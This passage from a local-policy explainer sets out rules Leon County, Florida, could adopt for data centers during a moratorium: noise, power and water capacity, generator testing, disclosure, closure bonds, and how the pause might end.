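A noise limit addresses the problem more directly, but its effect depends on how the county measures noise. The usual scale, A-weighted decibels, gives less weight to low-pitched sound, so a 60-decibel hum at 125 hertz registers as only about 44. The county could add a separate limit for low-pitched noise and measure at night, when background noise is low.

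Palm Beach's staff may require sound studies before approval. These studies predict noise, so Leon should also measure it once the equipment is running at full load. Enforcement would be the main difficulty, since quieting a finished building can be expensive and the owner may resist. The county would have more leverage if it tested each building before the owner could open the next.

### Proof of power and water

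A developer could get land-use approval before anyone knew whether a utility could serve the site. The county could require a signed commitment from the utility before issuing a building permit. The commitment should cover the full planned load and explain how the utility would meet its reserve target.

The county controls neither local electric utility, so it can't set the price a data center pays for power or address other customers' bills in the power contract. Because the city utility would gain revenue from the project, an independent engineer should check the utility's figures at the developer's expense.

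Athens' clean-energy requirement would reduce demand on the grid but could make a large project impractical. A data center running steadily at 50 MW would need about 200 MW of solar panels to match its annual electricity use. The panels would take up well over 1,000 acres, and the site would still need batteries or grid power at night. It is unconfirmed how much of a site's power Athens requires the owner to generate.

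Commissioners in Athens also asked for a rule on disclosing who gets power first in an emergency. Leon County has a particular reason to do the same, because hurricanes can cause long outages there.

The county should require developers to describe the whole cooling system and estimate water use for the hottest day and for a full year. A county limit on gallons could be challenged because under Florida law only the state can require water-use permits. Setting a standard for cooling equipment, or requiring proof that the local water system has enough capacity, would carry less legal risk.

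### Generator limits

Limits on backup generators would reduce noise and exhaust. The county could restrict testing to weekday afternoons and require the owner to test one engine at a time. Testing 21 generators this way, for 30 minutes each, would take about ten and a half hours a month. Testing several together would be louder but take less time.

The county would almost certainly have to exempt power failures from any generator limits, so the limits wouldn't help neighbors after a hurricane. A strict limit could also stop a data center from switching to its generators when the city utility needed it to use less power. Staff should settle this with the utility before writing the rule.

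### Disclosure and closure

A disclosure rule could require a developer to name the site's owner and operator and state the site's expected electricity and water use before the first hearing. This would address the complaint that residents learn about projects too late. It would not reveal early talks that state law keeps confidential. A developer also may not know its tenants when it applies.

The county could also require yearly reports. Laura Iyer of the Southern Sustainability Institute told Grady Newsource that reporting on data centers' energy use "would be huge". In Leon, staff could use the reports to compare actual energy use with what the developer had promised.

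A closure plan covers what happens if an owner goes bankrupt or leaves behind an empty building, fuel tanks and equipment. The county could require money or a bond to pay for cleanup, but nobody can reliably estimate that cost decades ahead. A cleanup that costs $5 million today would cost about $9 million in 20 years if prices rose 3 percent a year, so the county would need to review the amount regularly. A cleanup bond also wouldn't repay the utility for equipment it had built to serve the site.

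Some of these requirements could go into a development agreement, which is a contract between the county and a developer. Palm Beach's staff are also considering such agreements. They can cover details that don't fit in a general code, but developers usually want protection from later rule changes in return. That could be a bad deal for a county still learning about the industry.

### Four ways the pause could end

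If commissioners adopt rules in time, staff can review the next application under standards written for data centers. A developer could still challenge a standard. The rules would be easiest to defend if the county tied each one to a concern listed in SB 484, such as infrastructure capacity, environmental impacts or compatibility with nearby land uses. Noise and power rules fit that list better than a general demand for community benefits, which Athens is considering.

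Extending the pause would probably require another ordinance and two more hearings, so commissioners would have to start by about February 2028. An extension would also take the pause past 18 months, which Marion County's commissioners heard was the longest pause courts had upheld. A short extension to finish a nearly complete draft would be much easier to justify than another year after little progress in the first 18 months.

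A ban would avoid most of the technical work. Walton County cited SB 484 as specific authority for its ban, but that doesn't settle whether such bans are legal, and owners could still seek compensation. Leon's commissioners may not want a ban, since in July neither Maddox nor Welch ruled out data centers. The commission has since held its November installation meeting, but it is unconfirmed whether its membership changed.

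If the pause expires before the county adopts data center standards, the county returns to its ordinary review of large developments, and a developer could apply the next day. Florida courts have sometimes let local governments apply a new rule that was already pending when a developer filed, so commissioners could reduce the risk by starting hearings on the standards before the pause expires. The county would have a much weaker case for applying them if staff's draft had not yet reached a public hearing.
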